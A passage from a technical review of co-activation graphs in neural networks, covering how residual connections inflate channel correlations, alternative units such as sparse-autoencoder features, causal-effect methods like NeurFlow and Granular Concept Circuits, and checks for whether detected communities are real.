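This gives a correlation of 0.89 after one block and 0.71 after four, and it stays above 0.3 for 40 blocks. The longest stage of the 152-layer network has 36 blocks. With these variances, a channel's value at the end of that stage would still correlate at 0.32 with its value after the first block, although none of the blocks in between did anything to preserve it.

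Two different channels inherit correlation in the same way. If they enter a block with a correlation of 0.8, they leave it with 0.8/1.25 = 0.64. The correlation is 0.40 after four such blocks and first falls below 0.3 after the seventh. If two channels enter uncorrelated and a block adds the same values to both, they leave with a correlation of only 0.25/1.25 = 0.20. With a threshold of 0.3, as in Horta and colleagues' graph, the analyst would keep the inherited relation and discard the one the block created.

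Real branch outputs depend on the stream, since the block computes them from it. In a single block, this dependence can lower the correlation between a channel's incoming and outgoing values only to a limited extent. If the standard deviation of the branch output is a fraction s of the stream's, with s below 1, the correlation is at least √(1 − s²). In the example, s is 0.5, so the correlation can't fall below 0.87 however the branch depends on the stream. Dependence matters more over many blocks, because successive branches can together erase a channel's earlier content.

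### Evidence from comparisons of whole layers

Several studies show the effect in trained networks by using centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare whole layers instead of pairs of channels. Linear CKA sums the squared covariances between every channel of one layer and every channel of the other, then scales the total to lie between 0 and 1.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) tested CKA on ten-layer convolutional networks trained from different random starting weights. For each layer in one network, the most similar layer in another should be the one at the same depth. Linear CKA identified that layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and less for the other established measures. In a 62-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, the CKA similarities formed a grid because layers recorded after the residual addition resembled each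 other, while those recorded inside the blocks did not.

*Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* (2021) found the same pattern in a 50-layer network. Activations after neighbouring additions were highly similar, while the layers inside the branches were largely similar only to themselves. The paper attributes the similarity after additions to the residual connections, which carry activations forward, and interprets the low similarity inside the branches as a sign that each block makes a distinct change. In a co-activation graph of the whole network, recordings after the additions would probably produce many edges between blocks, and recordings inside the branches far fewer.

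Blocks can still perform computation when their outputs after the addition are highly similar. In very deep or wide networks, *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) found long runs of layers with nearly identical representations, which it calls block structure. The layers in such a run share a dominant principal component, the direction along which activations vary most, but each layer computes a nonlinear transformation of its input. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) examined these runs by recording activations before and after batch normalisation, activation functions and residual connections.

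A dominant component can also create correlations between channels that have nothing else in common. If one component accounts for 60% of the variance of every channel and the remaining variance is uncorrelated between channels, every pair of channels correlates at 0.6 or −0.6. The analyst should therefore check how much variance the largest component explains before looking for communities in a very deep or wide network. Repeating the analysis with that component removed shows which edges depend on it.

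### Removing the inherited part

The simplest remedy is to correlate the branch outputs fₐ and f_b instead of yₐ and y_b. In the example with an incoming correlation of 0.8, the branch outputs are independent, so the score drops from 0.64 to 0.

Branch scores have two main weaknesses. First, correlation ignores size, so two branch outputs can correlate perfectly even if they are too small to matter. Reporting each branch output's variance as a share of the stream's variance exposes such cases. Second, branch scores leave out the stream–branch terms. For example, a block that adds half of channel B's incoming value to channel A relates the two channels, but A's branch output need not correlate with B's.

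**Differences between blocks.** An analyst who has only the stream can subtract its value before a block from its value after it. In a pre-activation network with identity shortcuts, the difference is exactly the branch output. Subtracting across several blocks gives the sum of their branch outputs, so it misses contributions that cancel out, such as when one block raises a channel and a later one lowers it by the same amount.

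In the original block, the ReLU distorts the difference:

ReLU(x + F) − x = max(F, −x)

If the stream is at 0.2 and the branch output is −0.5, the difference is only −0.2. How much of a negative branch output survives depends on the stream, which brings back part of the relation the analyst wanted to remove. At a projection, plain subtraction doesn't work, so the analyst has to subtract the projected input.

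Rounding can also matter, because values between 64 and 128 are 0.0625 apart in the common 16-bit format, and that spacing may be coarser than the change a block makes. The difference between mean-pooled values equals the mean-pooled difference, so the analyst can pool first and doesn't need to store full feature maps.

**Partial correlation.** This measures the correlation that remains between two variables after linear regression has removed what a third variable predicts. With xₐ as the third variable, it is

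r(yₐ, y_b given xₐ) = [r(yₐ, y_b) − r(yₐ, xₐ) · r(y_b, xₐ)] / √[(1 − r(yₐ, xₐ)²)(1 − r(y_b, xₐ)²)]

In the example, r(yₐ, y_b) is 0.64, r(yₐ, xₐ) is 0.894 and r(y_b, xₐ) is 0.716. The product of the last two is also 0.64, so the partial correlation given xₐ is 0.

With real data, the control variables should include both incoming channels and often the rest of the stream, because the branch depends on all of it. Controlling for the whole stream requires many images. With 256 incoming channels, 1,000 images are enough for a rough estimate, but with 1,024 channels, a regression on the same number of images fits every output perfectly and leaves no variation to correlate.

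Partial correlation can also remove too much. If the block adds half of a third stream channel to both A and B, it changes them together, but the incoming stream predicts this change exactly. Controlling for the whole stream therefore removes the change and leaves only the part of the branch output that isn't a linear function of the stream.

The table compares the scores for four invented blocks. Stream variances are 1 and branch variances are 0.25, as before.

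| What the block does | Correlation of sums | Correlation of branch outputs | Partial correlation given the whole stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds unrelated values to two channels that already correlate at 0.8 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| Adds the same new, nonlinear feature to two unrelated channels | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| Adds half of a third channel to two unrelated channels | 0.20 | 1 | undefined |
| Adds half of B to A, and an unrelated new feature to B | 0.40 | 0 | undefined |

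Branch outputs are usually the best starting point because they are easy to interpret and require no regression. But no single score in the table handles all four blocks well. For pairs that matter to a conclusion, the analyst should report the four covariance terms separately, because they distinguish the inherited relation in the first row from the new relation in the last row, which branch outputs alone would not show.

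### The uncertain recording point in MobileNetV2

It can be hard to establish what a study recorded, as with Horta and colleagues' graph of MobileNetV2. They write that they collected the ReLU activation values from the last pointwise (1×1) convolution in each block, because that layer performs the block's last transformation.

*MobileNetV2* (Sandler, Howard and colleagues, 2018) describes that layer as linear. A typical block widens the input sixfold with a 1×1 convolution, filters each channel with a depthwise convolution, and then narrows the result with a second 1×1 convolution. ReLU6, a ReLU capped at 6, follows the first two steps but not the last. *Searching for MobileNetV3* (2019) confirms that the narrow inputs and outputs of these blocks have no nonlinearity. Sandler and colleagues omitted the nonlinearity because a ReLU destroys information when there are few channels, and adding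 one reduced performance in their experiments.

The standard network therefore has no ReLU values at the point that Horta and colleagues name. They may have recorded the linear output and misdescribed it, applied a ReLU of their own, used a modified network, or recorded a different layer. The number of nodes in their graph doesn't settle the question:

- Sandler and colleagues' table of layers has 17 blocks with 1,504 narrow output channels in total. Adding 32 channels for the first convolution, 1,280 for the last one and 10 output classes gives 2,826 nodes, well short of the 4,012 that Horta and colleagues report.
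- The text of both papers mentions 19 blocks rather than 17. Two extra blocks of the largest width, 320 channels, would raise the total only to 3,466.
- One wide layer from each block, in place of the narrow output, would give 8,458 nodes, which is far too many.

Without a ReLU, activations can be negative, so positive and negative values cancel when Horta and colleagues average a feature map. Suppose one image gives a channel an activation of 1 at half of the positions and −1 at the rest, while another image gives it 0.2 everywhere. The means are 0 and 0.2, so the second image ranks higher. With a ReLU before the averaging, the means are 0.5 and 0.2, and the order reverses. Spearman correlations depend on these rankings, so adding a ReLU could change both the correlations and the graph built from them.

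Horta and colleagues keep only positive correlations above 0.3, but the sign of a channel in a linear layer is arbitrary. If we reverse the sign of a narrow channel in every layer that produces it, and reverse the matching weights in every layer that receives it, the network computes the same function. However, a correlation of 0.6 with another channel becomes −0.6 and is dropped from the graph. More generally, correlations between linear channels depend on the choice of axes. If the recordings came from the linear outputs, absolute or squared correlations would have been safer.

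It is also unclear whether the recording point lies before or after the addition. *A Survey of Modern Deep Learning based Object Detection Models* (2021) notes that MobileNetV2 blocks have a shortcut only if they keep the size of the feature map. An identity shortcut also requires equal numbers of input and output channels, so only 10 of the 17 blocks in Sandler and colleagues' table have one. The other seven have no addition, so the output of the last convolution is the output of the block.

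If Horta and colleagues recorded after the addition, the same correlation between two channels could appear in the graph many times. The longest stage has four blocks, so each of its channels would have four nodes. Two channels that correlate at 0.8 after the first block could have 16 edges between their nodes. With the variances used above, the weakest of these edges would still have a correlation of 0.46, well over the threshold. The repeated edges would tend to keep these nodes in one community and raise the modularity. They wouldn't necessarily affect how the output classes group into animals and vehicles, but they could change which hidden channels share a community with those classes.

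### Residual streams in language models

Transformer language models also have a residual stream. Each layer adds the outputs of its attention and MLP modules to a shared vector, and no ReLU follows the addition. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts built co-activation graphs directly from this stream and tested how much of their structure comes from training.

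They studied three models, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each text sample, before each attention and MLP module. Each unit in their graphs is one coordinate of the stream, and they kept only its 20 strongest correlations. The graphs had between 6 and 87 communities per layer. The communities changed gradually with depth and had no sharp boundaries, as one would expect since the stream is a running sum.

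Every unit receives 20 edges even if the activations are pure noise, so the number of edges is not evidence of structure. With the 1,000 samples and 4,096 units used for Llama and OLMo, edges between unrelated units would represent absolute correlations above about 0.09.

Fernando and Guitchounts used OLMo's random starting weights, which its developers published with other training checkpoints, as a null model. They also tested whether the communities help describe how a layer changes the stream. They grouped the coordinates of the layer's Jacobian, a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each incoming coordinate on each outgoing one, by community. They then measured how much of the Jacobian this coarse description captured, compared with random groups of the same sizes.

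The communities did better than random groups in all 32 layers of the untrained model. The median advantage was 19.2 standard deviations, the largest of any model or checkpoint in the study. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that this kind of community structure comes partly from the architecture. The residual stream may explain much of the advantage. Most layers of the untrained model barely change the stream, so the communities before and after a layer should be similar. If the random groups before and after a layer were unrelated to each other, that similarity alone would give the real communities an advantage.

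A second result does depend on training. Some units have most of their edges inside one community, while others connect several. Fernando and Guitchounts measured this with the participation coefficient:

pᵢ = 1 − Σ(k_ic/kᵢ)²

Here k_ic is the total absolute edge weight between unit i and community c, and kᵢ is the unit's total over all communities. A unit with all its edges in one community scores 0, and a unit with equal weight in four communities scores 0.75. They tested whether the layer amplifies the 10% of units with the highest coefficients more or less than the 10% with the lowest. A layer amplifies a unit strongly if a small change in that unit causes a large change in the layer's output.

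| OLMo checkpoint | Layers that significantly amplify the boundary units more | Median difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0 of 32 | 0.01 |
| Step 471,000 | 14 of 32 | 0.12 |
| Step 1,413,814 | 24 of 32 | 0.25 |

Llama had the same relation in 16 of its 32 layers. In Gemma, it appeared in only 4 of 42 layers, and 13 layers amplified the boundary units significantly less. Fernando and Guitchounts report that the relation tends to be positive in layers that mostly stretch or shrink the stream along fixed directions, and negative in layers that mostly rotate it.

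The finding that no layer has the relation before training is more certain than the number of layers that have it afterwards. Fernando and Guitchounts tried four community-detection methods, and none found the relation in any layer of the untrained OLMo. In the fully trained model, the share of layers with the relation ranged from 12.5% to 75% depending on the method, and the count of 24 layers comes from the method with the highest share. The differences in amplification are also modest, and the checkpoints come from a single training run.

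Fernando and Guitchounts recommend that studies of activation graphs include an untrained network whenever possible. They removed the skip connection from the Jacobian by subtracting the identity matrix, but they built the communities from the residual stream, including everything it inherited from earlier layers. Graphs of the attention and MLP outputs before the addition would distinguish the communities each module creates from those the stream carries forward.

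## Directions, learned features and causal effects in place of raw channels

Fernando and Guitchounts's graphs connect individual coordinates of the residual stream. Such a graph depends on the choice of axes, because the same activations can be strongly correlated on one set of axes and uncorrelated on another. An analyst can look for better units than raw channels, such as directions or learned features, or replace correlation with a measure of how one unit affects another.

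### How the choice of axes changes correlation

Take two coordinates, a and b, that each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.8. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates:

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2

The variance of u is (1 + 1 + 1.6)/2 = 1.8, and the variance of v is (1 + 1 − 1.6)/2 = 0.2. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so u and v are uncorrelated. The rotation doesn't change the distance between any two inputs. Rotating by 22.5 degrees instead would leave a correlation of 0.69.

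For any number of channels, principal component analysis finds a rotation that makes the activations uncorrelated. Every layer therefore has a set of axes on which its correlation graph has no edges. In a convolutional layer, the rotation mixes the channels the same way at every position, as a 1×1 convolution does.

### When a network's own axes are special

A layer's axes are arbitrary if they can be rotated without changing the function the network computes. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) makes this argument for a linear network, f(x) = xW₁W₂. If O is a rotation, replacing W₁ with W₁O and W₂ with O⁻¹W₂ leaves the output unchanged, so nothing distinguishes the middle layer's original coordinates from the rotated ones.

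This argument fails for a ReLU, which acts on each coordinate separately. A ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the pair 45 degrees counterclockwise first gives (√2, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Because the result depends on the choice of axes, researchers say such a layer has a privileged basis.

*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* experimented on a small convolutional network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10. It applied a random rotation to a layer just before the nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained the later ones. Retraining could not undo the rotation. When it rotated and froze one layer after another, the error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had random weights.

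In a residual network, the strength of the claim depends on the recording point:

- Channels recorded after a ReLU have special axes.
- The stream of a pre-activation network has them too, because of the normalisation and ReLU at the start of each branch.
- The narrow linear outputs of MobileNetV2 have a weaker claim. The layers that read them mix all the channels, so the neighbouring weights could absorb a rotation.
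- The residual stream of a transformer is similar. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) contrasts it with the neurons of convolutional networks, which do impose a privileged basis.

Batch normalisation also makes training depend on the choice of axes. It would rescale u and v to the same variance, so rotating the axes back would give two uncorrelated coordinates instead of two that correlate at 0.8. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) names two similar influences on transformers: normalisation gains, which scale each channel separately, and the Adam optimiser, whose updates depend on the axes.

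The effect in language models is small but consistent. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) recorded 12 models' responses to 627 sentences. They matched each unit of one model to the most strongly correlated axis of another, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences. The correlation averaged 0.27 on the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference had the same sign in all 12 pairs of models, but the models' own axes fell well short of the best rotation they found. Communities among stream coordinates may depend heavily on partly arbitrary axes. An analyst can check this by rotating the stream at random and rebuilding the graph.

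Special axes needn't be the same in every network. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* also matched the neurons of separately trained residual networks one to one. The matched neurons correlated less than those of two untrained networks, except at the narrowest width. But Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, report that the responses of individual units recur across networks more than expected by chance, even in deep layers. According to de Varda and colleagues, later work by Khosla and others found that the axes of vision networks match each other better than randomly rotated axes do. These findings are compatible because comparing with untrained networks is a different test from comparing with rotated axes. A community of channels can be real in one network without a close counterpart in another.

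### Superposition

Even a layer with special axes may not have a separate channel for each feature. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has units by using directions that are not all at right angles. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can hold three that are 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, reading along its direction gives 1, and reading along either of the others gives −0.5, which a ReLU removes. If two features are active at strength 1, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works best when features are rarely active together.

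Features in superposition may not show up in a channel-level graph. Suppose four channels carry six features, and each feature activates a different pair of channels. Every image contains exactly one feature, and all six are equally common. Each channel is then active on half of the images and each pair on a sixth, so every pair has the same correlation (−0.33) and the same Jaccard overlap (0.2). The graph therefore has no communities, although the layer distinguishes six features.

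Changing how often the features occur can create communities. If the feature on channels 1 and 2 appears in half of the images and each of the other five features appears in a tenth, channels 1 and 2 correlate at 0.05, as do channels 3 and 4, while all other pairs correlate at −0.52. Community detection would group channels 3 and 4 together, even though the feature they share is no more common than the four features that link one of them to channel 1 or 2.

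Superposition is also a common explanation for polysemantic channels, which respond to several unrelated things. For example, InceptionV1's channel for cats and cars can link a group of cat channels to a group of car channels. Channel-level scores are therefore less reliable under superposition, but they are still useful to some degree. De Varda and colleagues point out that a unit with several meanings can still favour particular information more than a random mixture of units would.

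### Matrix factorisation

Matrix factorisation replaces the channels with a smaller number of mixtures of channels. For a convolutional layer, the procedure has four steps:

1. Record the activation vectors at many positions in many images, and stack them in a matrix X with one row per position and one column per channel.
2. Choose the number of mixtures, k.
3. Find two smaller matrices, U and V, that minimise the squared error ‖X − UV‖². Each row of V describes one mixture, and each row of U gives the amount of every mixture at one position.
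4. Treat each column of U as a unit, pool it over each image if necessary, and score the pairs.

Non-negative matrix factorisation allows no negative entries in U and V, so mixtures can add to each other but never cancel. It suits activations after a ReLU but not branch outputs or pre-activation streams, which contain negative values.

The table shows an example with two channels and two mixtures. The first mixture contains the channels in a 2 to 1 ratio, and the second in a 1 to 3 ratio.

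| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Amount of (2, 1) | Amount of (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The two channels are uncorrelated, but the amounts of the two mixtures correlate at −0.71. The channels themselves are an equally exact factorisation, with (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the mixtures, so the error cannot be used to choose between the two factorisations. Using fewer mixtures than channels narrows the choice but often leaves several good solutions, so the analyst should repeat the calculation from different random starts.

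Principal component analysis usually avoids this ambiguity, but its components are uncorrelated by construction, so it can't find units that correlate over the same rows. The number of mixtures, k, is also a choice. A small k merges distinct features, and any k below the number of channels leaves too few units to separate all the features of a layer in superposition.

The choice of layer and starting point also affects which concepts a method finds. CRAFT, a method for explaining image classifiers, uses non-negative factorisation to break concepts down across several layers. Kwon, Lee and Choi note in *Granular Concept Circuits* that CRAFT starts from the final classifier layer, so it finds only concepts that the classifier uses directly.

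### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns more features than the layer has channels but uses only a few of them for each input, which makes it better suited to superposition. It approximates an activation vector x as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is the feature's activation and b is a constant vector. An encoder calculates the feature activations, usually with one layer of weights and a ReLU, and a decoder adds up the directions. Training reduces the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty, commonly λ Σ fᵢ(x). A higher λ leaves fewer features active.

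In a convolutional layer, the activation vector at each position is one training example for an autoencoder. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1, with two to eight times as many features as channels. Most positions show background and produce small activations, so Gorton sampled ten positions per image, favouring those with large activations. An analyst who copies this step should calculate co-occurrence on a separate, unweighted sample, because the training sample exaggerates how often strong features appear.

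Several of the features were easier to interpret than the channels:

- The best-known channels in InceptionV1 detect curves at different angles, but there are gaps between the angles. Some of the new features responded to curves in those gaps.
- One channel responded to boundaries with fur on one side. The autoencoder separated it into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one.
- One channel responded to curves in two very different orientations. It split mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. With a stronger penalty, the combined feature weakened and the other two grew stronger.

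Gorton presents these results as examples, not as a systematic test. They are evidence that learned features can be better units than channels, but Gorton did not group the features by co-activation. The double-curve example shows that the units depend on λ, so an analyst should repeat any grouping with more than one value of λ.

What an autoencoder can find also depends on which activations it is trained on. The two deepest of the five layers are Inception modules, and Gorton at first trained on only one filter size in each. A later autoencoder trained on all the filter sizes in one of these modules showed that many features were spread across them. Even the feature most concentrated on the 5×5 filters had only about 80% of its positive weight there. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports examples of superposition across layers, which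 an autoencoder trained on a single layer would capture only in part. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead trains on the residual-stream activations of image patches in a vision transformer, where there is less reason to treat the original coordinates as natural units.

The autoencoder's approximation is never exact, and the co-activation graph omits whatever it misses. The autoencoder can also learn near-duplicate features. In one autoencoder for the vision model CLIP, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) counted around 1,700 features whose Jaccard overlap with their closest sibling exceeded 0.5. For DINO, another vision model, the count was around 700. Such pairs would form strong edges that may reflect redundancy rather than a relation between two concepts.

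A more basic difficulty is that autoencoders have trouble learning features that often occur together, which are the ones co-activation analysis is meant to find. In experiments on artificial data, *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) found clear signs of successful learning only when co-occurrence stayed below a threshold. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) explains that a standard autoencoder favours uncorrelated features because it selects all its features in one step. The paper's own autoencoder selects features one at a time, each based on what the previous ones left unexplained, and can represent features whose directions are more similar. Two autoencoders trained on the same layer can therefore give different co-activation graphs just because their encoders differ.

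### Counting which features occur together

Sparse features are zero on most inputs, so analysts often record only whether each feature is active. For two features, let n₁₁ be the number of inputs on which both are active, n₀₀ the number on which neither is, and n₁₀ and n₀₁ the numbers on which only the first or only the second is. Jaccard overlap leaves out n₀₀, while the phi coefficient uses all four counts:

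φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √[(n₁₁ + n₁₀)(n₀₁ + n₀₀)(n₁₁ + n₀₁)(n₁₀ + n₀₀)]

This is the Pearson correlation between two columns of zeros and ones, so it is 0 when the features are unrelated. The overlap coefficient divides n₁₁ by the number of inputs on which the rarer feature is active. The table shows all three measures, calculated from invented counts for 100,000 images.

| Pair | Images with each feature | Images with both | Jaccard | Phi | Overlap coefficient |
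|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and unrelated | 50,000 and 50,000 | 25,000 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Rare and related | 1,000 and 1,000 | 200 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| One always occurs with the other | 1,000 and 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The rare pair occurs together 20 times as often as expected by chance, but Jaccard overlap ranks it below the unrelated pair. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) had a related problem. It counted a feature as absent from another autoencoder if its best overlap there was below 0.1, but random sets of inputs the same size as a rare feature's set routinely fell below 0.1 too. It therefore compared each feature with 20 such random sets. Some of its features could also be negative, so it repeated the measurement for nonzero, positive and negative activations.

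Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, compared five co-occurrence measures, including these three, on about 16,000 features from the language model Gemma-2-2b. They counted a feature as active when its activation exceeded 1, and two features as co-occurring when both were active within the same block of 256 tokens. They grouped the features and tested how well the groups matched the features' directions. Phi gave the best match, which was far closer than with shuffled groups or random directions. This supports phi as a default, although the test used a language model and similar directions are only one sign of a meaningful group.

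Analyzing images requires the same choices of threshold and window. The window can be a position, a region or the whole image, and a larger window also pairs features that merely appear in the same scene, as pooling a channel does. An autoencoder with eight features per channel also produces about 64 times as many pairs as the raw channels.

Related features can form a star in the co-activation graph instead of a dense community. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes families in which specific features each occur with the same general feature but rarely with each other. An "animal" feature, for instance, might occur with both "dog" and "bird", which seldom share an image. A method that looks for groups in which most members are connected can miss such a family. The overlap coefficient is useful here because it is close to 1 between each specific feature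 and the general one.

### NeurFlow

Other methods connect two units if changing one affects the other. The usual test is to set a channel to zero, run the later layers and measure how much a later channel changes. The links have a direction, and they run only between layers because channels in the same layer don't feed into each other.

Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *NeurFlow*, use such links to trace how convolutional classifiers recognise a class. They call each channel a neuron. The method starts at the output neuron for the class and works backwards:

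1. It cuts images of the class into patches of several sizes and finds the 50 patches that activate the target neuron most strongly. These patches define the neuron's concept.
2. It looks for a small set of neurons in the preceding layer whose removal would replace as many of those 50 patches as possible. Testing every set would take too long, so it gives each neuron an importance score and keeps the 16 with the highest absolute scores.
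3. It repeats both steps for each selected neuron.
4. It sorts each neuron's patches into clusters based on the average activations they produce in the layer. Neurons join the same group if any of their clusters are similar.

The importance score uses integrated gradients. For a source activation x and a target activation y, it multiplies x by the average slope of y as the source rises from 0 to x. Suppose y equals x up to 1 and stays at 1 after that, and x is 3. The slope at 3 is zero, which would suggest the source has no effect. The average slope from 0 to 3 is 1/3, so the score is 1, the amount y would fall if x were zero.

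The links between layers therefore depend on causal effects, but the groups within a layer still depend on similar responses. A polysemantic neuron can belong to several groups, which helps with channels such as the one that responds to both cats and cars.

Cao and colleagues tested the method on ResNet50 and GoogLeNet (InceptionV1). Removing the selected neurons almost always changed a target's top patches more than removing random neurons from the same layer. For 50 random classes, they also removed selected neurons from the classifier down to a given layer. In GoogLeNet, removal down to layer 5a reduced accuracy to nearly zero, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. Keeping only the selected neurons preserved accuracy much better than keeping only random ones, though the results were unstable with four or eight neurons per target instead of 16.

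The importance scores are more reliable for single neurons than for large sets. In every layer tested, single-neuron scores correlated above 0.6 with the measured change in the target's top patches. The correlation fell as the sets grew towards 50 neurons, probably because adding separate scores doesn't account for how neurons interact. The method also missed some important neurons in GoogLeNet, where adding 50% more neurons to the selected sets improved performance by 25% in one late layer. The same change made almost no difference in ResNet50.

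Random neurons are a fairly weak comparison because many channels barely respond to a given class. Cao and colleagues also made stronger comparisons. Their selection changed the targets' top patches slightly more than a selection of the neurons with the largest connection weights did. It also overlapped considerably with the selection made by NeuronMCT, a method for finding neurons important to the output, with F₁ scores of 0.72 for ResNet50 and 0.79 for GoogLeNet (1 means identical sets). A comparison with the neurons that correlate most strongly with each target would show how much the effect scores add beyond co-activation.

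### Granular Concept Circuits

In a method published in 2025, Kwon and colleagues connect two neurons only if one affects the other and they share a response. They analyse one image at a time, starting from every neuron whose activation for that image ranks in the top 1% across all images, then look for links to the next layer.

The first score measures the source neuron's effect on each neuron in the next layer. The method sets the source to zero, records how far each neuron's activation falls, and divides each fall by the total. It counts increases as zero, so the circuit leaves out neurons that the source suppresses. The second score is the share of the source's most strongly activating images that are also among the target's. The method connects two neurons only if both scores pass a threshold, then repeats the process from each newly connected neuron until it finds no more links.

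Kwon and colleagues applied the method to VGG19, ResNet50, ResNet101, MobileNetV3 and a vision transformer. To test the circuits, they removed all their neurons and measured the logit, the class score before conversion to a probability. They compared this with removing the same number of neurons from outside the circuits or at random. The table gives the average logits over 100 images for the convolutional networks.

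| Neurons removed | ResNet50 | ResNet101 | VGG19 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.17 | 17.46 | 20.94 | 17.34 |
| In the circuits | 6.41 | 6.18 | 12.93 | 12.95 |
| Outside the circuits | 16.12 | 14.58 | 19.93 | 15.88 |
| Random | 15.66 | 13.80 | 19.03 | 15.01 |

Removing the circuits lowered the logit more than removing random neurons in all four networks, but the size of the difference varied. In ResNet50, the logit fell by 10.76, about seven times as much as with random removal. In MobileNetV3, it fell by 4.39, less than twice as much. The circuits also start from unusually active neurons, and removing active neurons tends to lower the logit more, however an analyst connects them. Removing equally active neurons from outside the circuits would show how much of the effect comes from the connections rather than the choice of starting neurons.

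In a more direct test, Kwon and colleagues removed individual links in the last block of ResNet50, strongest first, and performance fell. It fell slightly faster with a competing method based on gradients. They argue that their circuits are still more informative because each describes a single concept, whereas the competing method builds one circuit for the whole class.

### When effect and correlation disagree

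Suppose channels A and B always have the same activation, and channel C in the next layer has a positive weight for A and zero weight for B. C correlates equally with both, but only A affects it. Now suppose C instead adds A, subtracts B and adds an unrelated channel, D. A and B cancel, so C is uncorrelated with A, but setting A to zero still changes C whenever A is active.

Effect scores can also miss real dependence. If C takes the larger of A and B, and the two are equal, removing either one alone has no effect. Removing both would reveal the dependence, but there are far too many possible combinations to test. Kwon and colleagues therefore remove one neuron at a time and describe the result as an approximation.

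One of their figures includes pairs of neurons with a large effect but few shared images. They treat these links as spurious because the two neurons seem to represent unrelated things. Some of the links could still be important, since a channel for dogs may depend on an edge detector whose strongest images contain fences or buildings. Requiring shared images makes the circuits easier to interpret but removes links between simple features and the complex ones built from them.

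Residual connections complicate effect scores as well as correlations. Suppose a channel enters a block at 2.0 and the branch adds 0.1. Setting the incoming channel to zero removes 2.0 from the same channel in the sum, even if the branch doesn't use it. Several ResNet50 circuits from Kwon and colleagues link a channel to the same channel in later blocks. One links channel 1617 in three successive blocks, and another follows channel 861 through a series of blocks. These links may correctly describe how the value travels, but they are weak evidence that the blocks compute anything from it. To measure the computation, an analyst can set the channel to zero only where it enters the branch and leave the shortcut unchanged.

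The table matches common questions with definitions and lists a check for each.

| Question | Suitable definition | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Which channels respond to the same images? | Correlation of pooled channels | Does a ReLU or normalisation make the channels' axes special? |
| Which mixtures of channels summarise a layer? | Non-negative matrix factorisation | Do other random starts and values of k give similar mixtures? |
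| Which learned features occur together? | Phi coefficient between sparse features | Do the groups persist with a different penalty? |
| Are two learned features duplicates? | Jaccard overlap | Could their frequencies alone explain the overlap? |
| Does one feature occur only with another? | Overlap coefficient | Is the other feature active on nearly every input? |
| Which earlier channels drive a later one? | Effect of setting a channel to zero, or integrated gradients | Does the effect pass through the branch or only through the shortcut? |
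| Which connected channels also share content? | Effect and shared top images together | Which strong effects did the second condition remove? |

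## Testing whether the groups found are real

Community detection returns groups for almost any graph, including a graph of pure noise. A group of channels is worth interpreting only if it still appears when the analyst builds the graph in other reasonable ways, it differs clearly from groups found in random data and untrained networks, and removing it affects the network's output. The analyst also needs to know whether the channels have anything in common besides responding to the same class of image.

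### Building the graph

With a fixed threshold, the number of edges depends on how strongly a layer's channels correlate overall. A threshold of 0.3 keeps every edge in a layer where image brightness makes all pairs correlate at 0.4, but none in a layer where related pairs correlate at 0.25. Keeping the k strongest edges for each channel avoids this but, as in the residual-stream graphs, gives every channel edges even in noise. A sensible compromise is to keep the top k edges and then drop any that are no stronger than those in shuffled data.

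The way an analysis treats negative correlations can also change the groups it finds. Suppose two groups of five channels correlate at 0.6 within each group and at −0.6 between them. Taking absolute values gives all 45 pairs the same weight, so the groups disappear. Keeping only the positive edges recovers them. A signed method does too, and it also counts the negative edges as evidence for keeping the groups apart. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025), a study of recurrent networks, uses absolute correlations. These suit an analyst who wants to know which neurons carry related information, whether the correlation is positive or negative.

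The Louvain algorithm can leave a community disconnected by moving the node that links two of its parts into another community. The two parts then share a label but have no edge between them. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, found that up to 25% of Louvain communities in their tests were badly connected and up to 16% were disconnected. Their Leiden algorithm guarantees connected communities and runs faster, so there is little reason to prefer Louvain for new work. The problem matters most in sparse graphs and cannot occur when every pair of channels has an edge. Horta and colleagues used Louvain on a graph that kept only 2.3% of pairs, so some of their communities could be disconnected.

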